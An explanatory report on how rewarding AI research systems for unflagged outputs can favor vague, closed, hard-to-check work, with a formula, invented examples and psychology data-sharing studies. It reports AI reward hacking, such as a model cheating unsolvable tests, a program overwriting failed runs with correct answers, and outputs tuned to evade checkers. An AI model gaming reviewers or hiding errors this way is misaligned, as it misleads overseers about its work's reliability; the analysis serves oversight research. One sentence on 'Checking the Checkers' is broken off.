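# Rewarding AI research for surviving scrutiny, and why that can favor claims nobody can check

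## What does it mean to reward research for surviving scrutiny?

Science relies on scrutiny to sort good claims from bad ones. Reviewers read a paper before publication, other laboratories repeat its experiments, and readers write in when they find errors. A claim earns trust when it has gone through these checks and nobody has found a fault in it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could apply the same idea to systems that do research, by rewarding them for each output in which nobody has found an error.

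In this report, a *flag* is a reported error in a research output, whether from a reviewer, a replication, a correction or an automated checker. A *no-flag reward* is a reward an output earns because nobody has flagged an error in it within some period, which could be an hour or ten years. Such a reward favors correct work, because it gives critics less to find, but it also favors incorrect work whose errors are hard to find.

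### What AI research systems do

An AI research system connects language models to tools, such as a code interpreter and a literature search, to carry out some or all of the steps of a research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes one example, The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, where the acceptance rate was 70%.

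Newer systems do more. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a research problem, sets up the best published methods as baselines and runs the whole project without human help. It improved on the best human result in 86 of 107 problems drawn from recent conference papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment, in which they gave ordinary coding agents a scope, a folder of papers and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error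 in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

The AI companies use such agents on their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and its systems could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

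AI agents have done less well on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and two papers are a small sample. Still, as of late 2026, AI systems broadly produce research faster than people can judge it, and its quality varies a great deal from task to task.

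### Training and selection

A developer can apply a reward in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In selection, the developer generates many outputs and keeps the best, without changing the model.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same scorer for both training and selection. They trained one model to write machine learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to imitate conference reviewers and grade papers from 1 to 10. To save time, they had the writing model make up its experimental results. The model wrote three papers for each set of references, and training pushed it toward the highest scorer and away from the lowest. This raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised the average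 much further, to 7.02, compared with the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to human papers that conferences had accepted.

Human experts disagreed with the automated score. Three of them graded papers chosen by the best-of-100 method and gave them 4.8 on average, below the 5.5 that submissions to the same conference typically received. The panel was small and graded no unselected papers, so its grades can't show whether selection improved the papers slightly or not at all. They do show that selecting heavily on an imperfect score can move the score far from the judgment it was meant to stand in for.

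A system is *reward hacking* when it scores well on a reward in a way its designer did not want. The clearest cases come from coding. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given programming tasks that had no solution and tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. An AI could hack a no-flag reward without appearing to cheat, by writing a vague paper or one on a topic that no one else studies.

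Selection can apply a no-flag reward even where nobody sets out to train on flags. A laboratory does this when it publishes, cites or builds on only the outputs that nobody has faulted. Station, the environment for AI researchers in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), works somewhat like this. A reviewer agent assesses each paper, and accepted papers stay in an archive where later agents can read, cite and extend them. Later papers can therefore build on errors the reviewer missed.

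### Where flags come from

Human review is the most familiar source of scrutiny, but it misses many errors. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript. The machine learning conference NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line. Chance also plays a large part in review decisions. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

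AI review is much cheaper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study by Ahmad and colleagues in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. One journal that the agents founded handled 1,408 reviews for about $53. Its referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. These referees objected to a disclosed weakness about as often as to a concealed one, so their objections are a poor basis for a reward.

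Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same flaws. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

A stronger check is to run the work again. During a referee outage at the same journal, the agent serving as editor read the code of three queued submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One program had been overwriting failed attempts with the correct answer. Some systems now include this kind of check. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) presents a system in which a reviewer from a different model family reruns the study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. According to Nam and colleagues, Google's team audits ScientistTwo's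 papers by rerunning the released code, confirming that every cited work exists, and comparing the written method with the program line by line.

Replication goes further, since another team collects new data or rebuilds the experiment. It is slow and expensive, and few results are ever replicated. Correction is even slower, and may come years after publication, when a journal retracts the paper or another study shows where it went wrong.

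Mathematics has the strictest checker. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof and rejects any false step, however persuasive the prose around it. But the formal statement can differ from the claim the paper makes in words, so someone still has to read the statement. In one 2026 project that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition.

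### Why a developer would want such a reward

A no-flag reward is attractive because research is hard to judge directly. Bowkis and colleagues separate *crisp* tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from *fuzzy* tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Most research contains a good deal of both, such as proving a theorem, which is crisp, and deciding what a set of experiments implies, which is fuzzy. A developer can write an automatic test for the crisp parts and train on it. No such test exists for the fuzzy parts, and human judgment is systematically wrong on some of them.

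Waiting for real-world evidence to show whether a claim is true is often impractical. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that AI systems in biomedicine have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, because each laboratory or clinical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Flags seem to avoid this problem. Critics already produce them when they review and use research, and nobody has to define good research first. A critic only has to find one thing wrong. The record also improves over time, as more people have the chance to look for flaws. Bowkis and colleagues observe that repeated testing has corrected many errors of individual judgment in physics, though it has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

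### Why silence is ambiguous

Three probabilities determine how strongly an unflagged record suggests that the work is correct. The *error rate*, e, is the probability that an output's main claim is wrong. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that a wrong claim is flagged. The *false-flag rate*, f, is the probability that a correct claim is flagged. A developer who uses a no-flag reward wants to lower e, but observes only whether a claim was flagged, which depends on all three probabilities.

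An output may have no flags because it is right or because nobody looked for errors. The Purdue agents' output included months of unread notes and proofs. It had attracted very few flags by the time of its release, but that was almost no evidence that the unread part was right. The human literature has the same problem on a larger scale. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, whereas journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, by Gusev and Bernal Neira's summary. A gap this large suggests that many weak findings go unflagged until somebody checks them, even though a failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong and retraction is the most severe kind of flag.

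The remaining possibility is that people looked but could not have found the error. *Checkability* is how easily a competent outsider could find an error if there were one, so high checkability means a high d. It depends partly on what the author releases. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. An outsider can therefore usually read the program, but often can't confirm that it produced the reported numbers.

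Checkability also depends on the subject. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial that has not yet taken place. A reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the reasoning is coherent, but cannot check the outcome. Nobody is hiding anything, but the prediction could not be shown wrong until the trial was run, whatever its merits.

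Time alone does not resolve the ambiguity. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, which had survived for decades mostly because no one had a test that could have shown it was wrong.

A no-flag reward is the same in each of these situations. If an AI research system can influence how checkable its work is, for example through its choice of topic, wording or released data, it can raise its reward without making fewer errors. A short formula gives the size of this incentive.

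### What developers do today

No developer appears to have described training a research system by rewarding it for a long-run record of unflagged work. Evidence about how AI systems would respond to such a reward therefore has to come from several related practices.

The closest method in common use is a reward from an AI reviewer. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) surveys this approach and treats CycleResearcher as its leading example. A related method grades research plans against a checklist. In the version described in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), an item counts only if the grader lists no violations. This amounts to a no-flag reward with a single critic and no waiting period. Both methods produce a verdict within minutes, based on what one model notices in a text.

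*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding a long-run record. It trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger of the model's two main versions chose correctly 83% of the time. A smaller version then served as the reward for another model that proposed research ideas. This reward draws on years of the scientific community's behavior, but it measures citations rather than flags, and a paper that nobody reads gets neither. Training on citations therefore pushes a system toward work that attracts attention, while a no-flag reward could push it away from such work.

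*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies often evaluate deployed agents by how often users disapprove of their actions. This is close to rewarding agents for surviving scrutiny, but a tired user who skims a plan and approves it leaves the same record as one who checked it carefully. If the company trains on those approvals, the resulting agents may write confident, easily skimmed summaries. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes governing populations of research agents through review and reputation, with independent review of competing proposals deciding which agents receive computing time. An agent's reputation could then easily come to depend on how rarely anyone had caught it in an error.

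## Why does this reward pay for claims that are hard to check?

An author can earn a no-flag reward by being right or by being hard to check. How much each helps depends on the error rate e, the detection rate d and the false-flag rate f.

### The chance of avoiding a flag

A flag can come about in two ways. Either the claim is wrong and a critic catches it, which has probability e × d, or the claim is correct and a critic objects anyway, which has probability (1 − e) × f. Subtracting both from one gives the chance that the output survives:

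P(no flag) = 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f

Epidemiologists use the same identity for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the share of people who test positive as the share who are sick times the test's chance of detecting the disease, plus the share who are healthy times its chance of a false alarm. Here, an error corresponds to the disease and a flag to a positive result. But an author who is rewarded when no flag is raised has a reason to make the test less sensitive, which a patient rarely has.

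If an author lowers e by one percentage point and changes nothing else, the chance of survival rises by (d − f) points. If the author instead lowers d by one point, the chance of survival rises by e points. So whenever e is greater than d − f, hiding errors raises the chance of survival more, per point of change, than avoiding them.

That condition is easy to meet when critics are poor at telling good work from bad. In the agent-run journal that Maier described, the AI referees objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones, so d is about 0.69 and f about 0.63. With a gap of 0.06, hiding would earn more reward than accuracy for any author who is wrong more than about 6% of the time. The sample is too small to estimate the gap precisely, but referees who object to nearly everything give authors little incentive to be accurate.

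Each kind of change also reduces the gain from the other. A lower d makes d − f smaller, so an author whose work is already hard to check gains less from making it accurate. A lower e reduces the gain from making work hard to check. Two systems with the same reward can therefore diverge, one toward careful and open work and the other toward careless and obscure work.

Lowering the error rate e by one point usually takes a different amount of effort from lowering the detection rate d by one point, which the comparison so far ignores. If these take c_e and c_d in effort, lowering d raises the reward more per unit of effort when e/c_d is greater than (d − f)/c_e. Lowering e may take another month of experiments, while lowering d may only require not publishing a dataset, which saves the work of cleaning and documenting it.

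False flags give authors another reason to withhold data. Lowering f by one point raises survival by (1 − e) points, which is a large gain for an author who is usually right. Critics with less material to examine will probably make fewer mistaken objections as well as fewer correct ones, so even careful authors with few errors to hide can benefit.

### An open paper and a closed paper

The following invented numbers show how the formula works. An open paper includes its data and code and makes a precise claim. A closed paper omits its data, makes a vague claim, and is twice as likely to be wrong.

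| | Open paper | Closed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 20% | 40% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 10% |
| False-flag rate (f) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of no flag | 84% | 94.8% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are correct | 90% | 62% |

The chance of no flag is 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) − (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.84 for the open paper and 1 − (0.4 × 0.1) − (0.6 × 0.02) = 0.948 for the closed one. The last row divides the papers that are both correct and unflagged by all the unflagged papers, which gives 0.76/0.84 for open papers and 0.588/0.948 for closed ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this standard formula for how far to trust a negative test.

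The closed paper earns the reward more often despite its errors. An open author would have to cut the error rate from 20% to about 0.4% to match it through accuracy alone.

Small changes to an open paper, however, can favor reducing errors over hiding them. Cutting errors by one point adds 0.55 points of survival, while cutting detection by one point adds only 0.2. Unless cutting detection by a point takes less than about a third as much effort as cutting errors by a point, an author who makes only small adjustments has no reason to leave the open style. Moving fully to the closed style is still worthwhile, and selection among very different outputs can make that move in one step because it compares finished papers regardless of how they were produced.

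Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of open and closed papers, and each type grows in proportion to its survival rate. Each round multiplies the ratio of closed to open papers by 0.948/0.84, or about 1.13. After ten rounds, closed papers make up about 77% of the output. The overall flag rate has fallen from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the error rate has risen from 30% to 35%. A developer who tracked only flags would see them fall by more than a quarter and conclude that the research had improved.

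Correcting for missed errors would not help if the developer used outdated values of d and f. The medical formula can be turned around to estimate the error rate from the flag rate:

e = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

A developer who measured d and f only on open papers would estimate that errors fell from about 10% to 5% over the ten rounds. When d equals f, the formula cannot give an estimate, because flags are then equally likely for correct and wrong claims.

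### The parts of the detection rate

A critic flags a wrong claim only if they look at it, have the materials to test it, find it definite enough to contradict, and spot the fault. The detection rate is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. This is a simplification, since a reader can catch some mistakes, such as a wrong sum, without the data.

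Because the chances multiply, a modest obstacle at each step can lower d sharply. If each step has an 88% chance, d is about 60%, as in the open paper. If each chance falls to 56%, d falls to about 10%, as in the closed paper, even though no single step there has to look suspicious.

An author can make a claim less likely to be checked by choosing an obscure topic. Attention does seem to matter in human research. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) note that journals with a higher impact factor retract more papers, and they attribute this at least partly to the extra attention those papers receive. An AI system could get the same protection by producing a lot of work, since a reviewer with ten thousand notes to read will not open most of them.

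When researchers withhold their data, a critic may suspect that an analysis is wrong but be unable to prove it, so the critic never flags the analysis.

Vague wording makes a claim hard to check. An experiment can contradict the statement that a training method raises accuracy by four points on a named test, but it can hardly contradict the statement that the method may improve performance in some settings. The vague statement is also more likely to be true, so it lowers e as well as d. Both changes improve its score under the formula, which leaves out how much the reader learns.

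Omission and complexity make the fault itself harder to spot. A paper that leaves out its failed runs gives the reader no sign that there were any, and a long chain of reasoning has more steps where an error could be.

Errors can also become harder to spot simply because the author is more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, so their solutions looked sound. Nobody had trained these models to get past the checker. Newer models have since replaced them, but the problem will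 persist wherever the system writing the research improves faster than the system checking it.

### No intent to deceive is needed

In the example of the two papers, the closed style spread without any author changing anything, because closed papers survived more often. Reinforcement learning can work the same way, whether or not the model represents why some outputs scored well.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated this process in human science using 100 laboratories, each with its own level of effort. A laboratory that puts in less effort can run more studies but gets more false positives. New results count toward a laboratory's success only if they are positive. Successful laboratories start new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes, while old laboratories close. Effort declines and false discoveries rise, even though no laboratory decides to lower its effort.

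The two researchers then added replication to the model, with a penalty of 100 times the value of a publication for any laboratory whose result failed to replicate. Effort still fell to very low levels, even when half of all studies were replications, because ["some labs will avoid being caught"]. In a simpler version of the model, with enough replication, the average careful laboratory could do better than the average careless one. But a few careless laboratories produced no false positives or were never caught, and these had the highest scores, so selecting the top performers meant selecting careless ones. Best-of-100 selection of AI papers has the same weakness, since it also picks only from the highest scores.

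Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a coding error in the original that stopped a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate from affecting what it studied. Once they fixed this, replication rose for a while to nearly 100% of studies, because quick, low-effort replications were well rewarded, then fell as effort declined. The original code had been available with the paper since 2016, but Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the mistake. A fault can have a low detection rate even in a fully open paper with a precise claim, if finding it means doing the work again.

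The simulation supports the claim that selection can make research worse without dishonesty. It does not test whether selection makes research harder to check, because it rewards the number of publications and every laboratory in it is equally easy to check.

### Effort moves to what is measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers paid per item may similarly produce more items of lower quality or wear out the machines.

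In the model, the worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, and divides effort among the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and without some care the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how to split them. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. With only a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

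A no-flag reward is given when nobody flags a problem in the research. It does not reward making claims easy to check, choosing important questions or writing clearly. Releasing data, recording random seeds and stating a claim precisely all take work, so a system that neglects them saves effort and also makes its research harder to fault.

The incentive here is stronger than in the contractor's case. Carelessness benefits the contractor only by freeing up time, whereas an author with a no-flag reward gains directly from lower checkability, by e points for every point of d. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this kind of situation in a footnote about workers who manipulate the measure of their own performance. They conclude that the employer should set the bonus by weighing the resources lost to manipulation against the useful work the bonus encourages.

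The model also gives a reason for optimism. The two tasks conflict because effort on one makes effort on the other harder, but when tasks support each other, a bonus for the measured one increases effort on both. Accuracy and checkability may partly support each other. A researcher who prepares code for release often finds bugs in it, and a precise claim is easier for its own author to test. To the extent that openness helps researchers to be right, a no-flag reward would encourage openness too. The formula leaves out this effect because it holds e steady while d changes.

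*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. An AI agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, but the evaluation scores only some of them. If the designer values an unscored quality at w, the agent behaves as if its value were (1 − λ)w, where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the agent's behavior. For a scored quality, the agent adds an extra amount to this value. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ between zero and one, the agent puts less effort into unscored qualities than the designer would want, at least when effort is equally productive across qualities.

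Wang and Huang add that tools make the problem worse. Each pair of interacting tools adds a way for the work to go wrong, such as feeding one program's output into another incorrectly. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters. This applies to AI research systems because they use many tools. The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size. The size depends on λ, which they do not measure for any real system, and a small λ would make the problem minor.

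### Errors collect where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at errors instead of effort. They consider AI agents that do AI safety research and assume the agents are not secretly working against their developers. Training on human feedback makes the agents produce research that looks correct to human judges. That research is also correct where the judges are reliable, but where they are systematically wrong, training cannot remove the errors they miss and may reward them. The remaining errors are then mostly ones reviewers are unlikely to catch.

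As another invented example, suppose that 10% of outputs contain an obvious error, which critics catch 90% of the time, and another 10% contain a subtle error, which they catch 10% of the time. The error rate is 20%, the detection rate is 50%, and, assuming no false flags, the flag rate is 10%. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The error rate falls to 11%, the detection rate to about 17%, and the flag rate to 1.9%. The research has improved, but errors have fallen by only 45%, compared with about 80% for flags.

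This version is fairly benign, since errors remain in the blind spot only because training has removed them everywhere else. It would be worse if subtle errors also became more common, as the closed papers did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this could happen if continued training makes errors steadily harder to spot, or if AI agents produce so much work that reviewers hurry and miss more. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model behaves deceptively might give the test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model. They argue for all this without reporting an experiment that compares the errors before and after such training.

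The closest measurement comes from a system for answering mathematics questions cheaply. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model answer the questions and a second model, the verifier, accept or reject each answer without seeing the correct solutions. They then trained the small model on corrected versions of the rejected answers. By the verifier's count, the error rate of the answers the system delivered stayed near 3% throughout, but the true rate, which the researchers calculated from the correct solutions, varied between 14% and 32%.

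The gap is large enough to be credible even though the researchers ran the training only once. But the training made the small model worse at mathematics with every teacher they tried, so the experiment can't show whether an improving model's errors would shift toward those the verifier misses. For that case they offer a theoretical limit. If training uses only the errors a checker catches, the error rate in accepted answers should level off near the starting error rate times the share of errors the checker misses. For the open paper this would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

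Rajput and colleagues also tested a stronger verifier on harder problems. It caught about 95% of wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about one in seven correct answers. Even so, d − f would be about 0.8, which gives a far better incentive for accuracy than a weak checker does.

### Larger penalties do not change the balance

Punishing flags more heavily does not favor accuracy over hiding. Suppose an unflagged output earns R and a flagged one loses L. The expected reward is then (R + L) × P(no flag) − L. Raising L multiplies the gains from accuracy and from hiding by the same factor, so the comparison between e and d − f stays the same. It also makes methods that take more effort worthwhile, both for accuracy and for hiding.

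Law enforcement has the same problem. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that a penalty discourages an offense but also encourages those who still commit it to put more effort into not getting caught. A longer sentence for securities fraud, for example, deters some fraud but leads the remaining offenders to hide theirs better. Punishing concealment creates the same problem again, because offenders then have a reason to hide the concealment too. Sanchirico concludes that gathering evidence in ways that make it harder to hide often works better than raising penalties. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, formally modeled offenders who can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught, and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

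The comparison with crime is imperfect because a fraudster knows about the fraud, while a researcher usually does not know which of their claims are wrong. Researchers therefore decide how much to release based on how likely an error seems. Sanchirico observes that innocent people also take steps to avoid wrongful prosecution, though on a smaller scale. Large penalties for flags would give careful researchers a similar reason to withhold their data.

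### When the incentive disappears

The incentive to hide errors depends on authors being able to lower d, the chance of detection. They have far fewer ways to do this if the developer assigns the topic, requires a definite claim and gives every critic full access to the data and code. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a related point about employment, where rules about what workers may do can replace bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

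Evidence from reinforcement learning fits this. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of research on training with imperfect automatic checkers, finds that *Checking the Checkers* (2026)

In the surveyed training runs, the kind of error a checker made mattered more than how often it erred. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that the model could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. Training against a critic whose misses follow a pattern can therefore teach a model to exploit that pattern.

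Even a fixed detection rate, d, has to be higher than the false-flag rate, f, for the reward to favor being right. If critics object more often to surprising truths than to familiar mistakes, d − f is negative and the reward favors being wrong. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that d falls as the author becomes more capable, even if the rules and the checker stay the same.

The incentive to hide errors also disappears when e is zero and is weak when e is small. An author who is wrong 1% of the time gains only a hundredth of a point from each one-point drop in detection, though the author still has an incentive to avoid false flags. Error rates this low are plausible for computer-checked formal proofs but much less plausible for open-ended questions, where a developer most needs a substitute for direct judgment.

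Finally, the scorer can account for the detection rate d, either by adjusting the score for how hard critics tested the claim or by treating their unexplained silence as a bad sign. A scorer who knew both papers' detection rates could rank them by how likely each is to be correct if no one flags it. The open paper would rank higher, at 90% against 62%. The scorer would need to estimate d from something other than the flags, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the critics find.

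## Do researchers who withhold data make more errors?

Authors who make more errors gain more from being hard to check. If human researchers respond to that incentive, papers whose authors withhold their data should contain more errors than papers whose authors share it. Psychologists have been testing this prediction since 2011. Because they could not reanalyze the withheld data, they counted a kind of error that a reader can find in the printed paper.

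### Recomputing a p-value

Most psychology papers support their claims with significance tests. Each test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which is larger when the pattern in the data stands out more from random variation. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05.

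Papers usually print the test statistic, the p-value and the degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people and groups took part. The statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it without the data. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, give the example of a result printed as F(1, 88) = 3.07, p = .02, where F is the test statistic and 1 and 88 are the degrees of freedom. The recomputed p-value is .083. This mismatch is a *consistency error*, and it is also a *decision error* because it changes whether the result counts as significant.

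Rounding can't explain this example, since every F that rounds to 3.07 gives a p-value of about .083, but it does explain many smaller mismatches. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, discuss a result printed as t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. Recomputing the p-value from 2.0 gives .055, but the t-value before rounding could have been close to 2.05, which would put the p-value just under .05. They therefore don't count such results as errors.

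Recomputing shows that the printed numbers disagree, but not which of them is wrong or why. In the first example, the p-value of .02 would be correct if F were about 5.6, so the authors may have mistyped the F. Many such errors are probably copying mistakes, though in one survey that Nuijten and colleagues cite, a fifth of psychologists admitted to rounding p-values down.

These errors are common. Nuijten and colleagues checked 16,695 psychology articles and found at least one consistency error in half of them and at least one decision error in about one in eight.

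### The 2011 finding

In 2005, the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues requested the data from 141 recent papers to see how much a few extreme values affected the results. The papers came from four leading journals of the American Psychological Association (APA). Every corresponding author had signed an agreement to share data for this kind of check, but 73% did not share their data.

In *Willingness to Share Research Data* (2011), Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar checked 49 of these papers for errors. They chose papers from the two journals whose authors had shared data most readily and where nobody had declined for ethical or ownership reasons. The papers reported 1,148 significant results, and 21 of the papers came from authors who had shared at least some data. The researchers copied the printed numbers by hand and recomputed every p-value in a spreadsheet. Five students who did not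 know which authors had shared data collected a sample of the same numbers, which almost always matched the researchers' own.

In 47 of the 49 consistency errors, the printed p-value was too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Papers without shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the errors. About 6% of their results had an error, compared with 2% for papers whose authors had shared their data.

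Papers that report more results have more chances to contain an error, so Wicherts and colleagues used a regression that adjusted for the number of results. It modeled the logarithm of the expected number of errors in each paper, and the coefficient for sharing data was −0.83. Since e^−0.83 is about 0.44, a paper with shared data would be expected to have about 56% fewer errors than a similar paper without shared data.

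The difference was starker for decision errors. All seven papers with at least one came from researchers who had not shared their data. If sharing and decision errors were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. Papers without shared data also had a larger share of p-values just under the threshold, where a different analysis could most easily make a significant result nonsignificant. About 17% of their p-values fell between .03 and .05, compared with 9% in the other papers.

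### Hiding or disorganization?

These findings are consistent with authors withholding data to protect weak results, but also with some researchers being less organized than others, a possibility Wicherts and colleagues raise. A disorganized researcher may copy numbers incorrectly and be unable to find the data when somebody asks for it, without having anything to hide.

The replies to the data requests are consistent with authors failing to share because they were disorganized. Of the 28 authors who did not share, 13 never answered. Three refused because they had lost the data or had no time to retrieve it and write a codebook, the document that explains what each variable means. The other 12 promised to send the data later but still had not after six years. They commonly said that the data was not readily available or still needed a codebook. An author worried about errors might have given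 the same excuses, so the replies can't rule out that some authors were hiding errors.

Wicherts and colleagues cite a survey of 192 Dutch psychologists that makes the excuses more believable. Only a third said they archived their data, and many of those just kept it on their own computer, on discs or on a shelf. Claesen and colleagues summarize other surveys, in which researchers mentioned ethical restrictions and lack of time, but also worried that others would misinterpret their data or publish from it first.

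The reason researchers withhold data matters a great deal for predicting the effect of a no-flag reward, though it makes little difference to a reader who wants to check a paper. Researchers who withhold data to hide errors would presumably withhold more if the reward for going unflagged were larger, whereas disorganized researchers aren't responding to the reward at all.

### Three studies of open data

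If sharing data makes researchers more careful, journals that ask for data should publish fewer errors. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, including Wicherts, tested this in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (2017). They expected that authors who planned to release their data would double-check their results first, and that authors who doubted their results would avoid journals that required data.

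To cover thousands of articles, they used a free program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in APA format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding and, if the article mentions them, for one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and so have smaller p-values.

One study compared two similar journals on decision making. *Judgment and Decision Making* began encouraging authors to submit their raw data in 2011, while the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* had no such policy. Contrary to the hypothesis that sharing data reduces errors, the average share of results with a consistency error rose from 9.7% to 11.0% in the journal with the policy and fell from 9.1% to 7.0% in the other. The sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

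A larger, preregistered study compared the publisher PLOS, which began requiring open data in March 2014, with *Frontiers in Psychology*, a journal with a looser policy. The error rate rose from 12.5% to 13.5% at PLOS and from 13.1% to 16.2% at *Frontiers*. The difference between these increases was statistically significant and is the paper's best evidence that a data policy helps. But decision errors showed no similar difference, and articles that came with data had no fewer errors than articles that did not. If the policy did slow the rise in errors, it apparently did so through something other than the data sharing itself.

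The remaining study looked at *Psychological Science*, which in 2014 began printing badges on articles with open data, open materials or a preregistered plan. After adjustment for other factors, articles with an open-data badge had fewer errors in 2014, but not in 2015 or 2016. Errors across the journal may have fallen slightly after it introduced the badges, depending on how one averages them.

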